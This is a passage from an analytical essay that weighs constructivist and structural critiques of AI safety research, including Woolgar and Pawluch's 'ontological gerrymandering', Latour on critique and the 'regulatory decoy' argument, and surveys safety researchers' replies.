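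Other structural work answers these critiques better. Vertesi and colleagues want stronger competition enforcement and higher taxes on capital gains, and they prefer the EU's Digital Markets Act to its AI Act because the former targets powerful companies. Carvalho's proposals on competition already include much of what they ask for.

### Whether the critics question their own facts

Sociologists have turned constructivism on constructivists before. Steve Woolgar and Dorothy Pawluch did so in *Ontological Gerrymandering* (1985), which examines studies of how conditions come to count as social problems. In one of their examples, researchers studied why American officials had called marijuana addictive and later stopped. The researchers said the drug had stayed the same, so they looked for an explanation in the officials' circumstances. But "the drug stayed the same" is also a claim about marijuana,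 and the researchers accepted it without asking how anyone knew. Woolgar and Pawluch compared this to gerrymandering, in which politicians draw electoral boundaries to suit themselves, because the researchers had drawn the boundary between doubtful claims and plain facts where it suited their explanation.

Vertesi and colleagues use the same term to criticize people in the AI debate who keep changing which aspect of AI they are talking about, but it also fits their own paper. They write that nobody can resolve what AI is or what it can do, because the vagueness serves the industry. They then resolve part of the question themselves by attributing AI's most lasting effects to networks of power rather than to "an effective chatbot or sloppy video generator". That is a factual claim about how much the technology matters, and the hacking ability of OpenAI's Astra model is evidence against it.

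They are much less sceptical of claims about power. They take the very high stock market valuations of a few companies as a sign of concentrated power more than of useful technology. Those valuations may also reflect investors' expectations that the companies will sell a great deal.

Constructivists have several answers. Vertesi and colleagues can reply that they do not treat power as a natural fact, because they explain how people build it through investments, partnerships and data centres, and they think others can still contest it. The sociologist Joel Best argued more generally that researchers may rely on the best available evidence about a condition while they study the claims people make about it, since nobody can question everything at once. Peter Ibarra and John Kitsuse were stricter and advised sociologists to study only the claims. Their approach is consistent, but a researcher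 who followed it could not say that AI companies have too much power, only that some people claim they do.

Best's position suits this dispute better, as long as both sides may use it. If critics can cite ownership records as evidence of power, safety researchers can cite tests as evidence of what AI can do. The same standard applies to structural analysts who investigate every company's incentives but never ask whether the companies are really in a race.

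### When critique helps the other side

Bruno Latour helped develop the ideas about networks that Vertesi and colleagues use, and he later worried about the effect of critique on public life. For decades he had shown how much work goes into making a scientific fact. In *Why Has Critique Run out of Steam?* (2004), he was dismayed that a Republican strategist had advised his party to stress the lack of scientific certainty about climate change. Latour also described a way of arguing that makes critics impossible to refute. They tell people who value something that they have projected their own wishes onto it, and if those people insist that they chose freely, the critics reply that hidden social forces made the choice.

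Both worries apply to the idea of a regulatory decoy. Vertesi and colleagues argue that powerful companies seek regulation to protect their position, as when Sam Altman asked the US Senate in 2023 for an agency to license AI developers. David Sacks, who opposed a new system of rules for the industry, made a similar accusation against Amodei's plan. The idea can also explain too much. On this account, Altman asks for licences to keep out newcomers, and later supports a president who removes rules because he is adapting to political pressure. Both explanations may be true, but then nothing Altman says about regulation could count against the theory.

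The theory can be tested if it is about the effects of a rule. Suppose a licence costs every developer $50 million a year. A company with revenue of $10 billion loses 0.5 per cent of its revenue, while one with revenue of $100 million loses half, so the rule protects large companies. If the law exempts small developers, that advantage disappears. Researchers could then check whether the largest companies' market share grew after the law passed, without guessing at anyone's motives.

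Vertesi and colleagues can reply that their argument isn't false just because Sacks finds a version of it useful. They also say which laws they would support, so they don't oppose regulation in principle. Their advice to follow where chips, data and money go is close to Latour's request that critics help people understand the things they care about instead of debunking those things. They are less convincing when they warn that even attention to biased algorithms and suicides involving chatbots can serve the industry, because they give people who work on those harms little idea of how to avoid serving the industry.

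### Replies from safety researchers

Safety researchers have answered Lazar and Nelson mostly by agreeing with them. Four months after the editorial, Lazar helped organise a two-day meeting between safety researchers and people who study fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics (Stanford HAI, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, 2024). The closest thing to a written reply is *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* by Curtis, Iyer and colleagues (2025), including the safety researchers Victoria Krakovna and David Krueger. They cite the editorial, acknowledge that different priorities have led to conflict between the camps, and propose research that treats AI systems as parts of larger systems that include people.

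Critch (2024), in *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, concedes one of the critics' main points, though he does not reply to them. He tells colleagues who would rather not think about corporate ethics and geopolitics that no area of technical research, including alignment, is certain to help humanity.

Researchers can also adopt the critics' vocabulary without answering their objection about definitions. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) writes that safety depends on how people develop, evaluate and use systems within institutions. He proposes eight principles to make safety claims easier to check. They are needed, since none of the ten alignment papers in his pilot study cited an independent test of its central claim. Better checking would make such papers more reliable, but it would not give outsiders a say in which dangers the papers study.

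Direct answers to the other five critiques are harder to find. Vertesi and colleagues would probably distrust the research agenda as well, because they argue that inviting more people to shape AI can reinforce the belief that it is inevitable. They would have some reason to, since Curtis and colleagues find common ground in a shared "desire for beneficial outcomes from AI deployment", which presupposes that somebody will deploy it. That common ground leaves out refusing to build a harmful system, which DAIR considers a legitimate choice.
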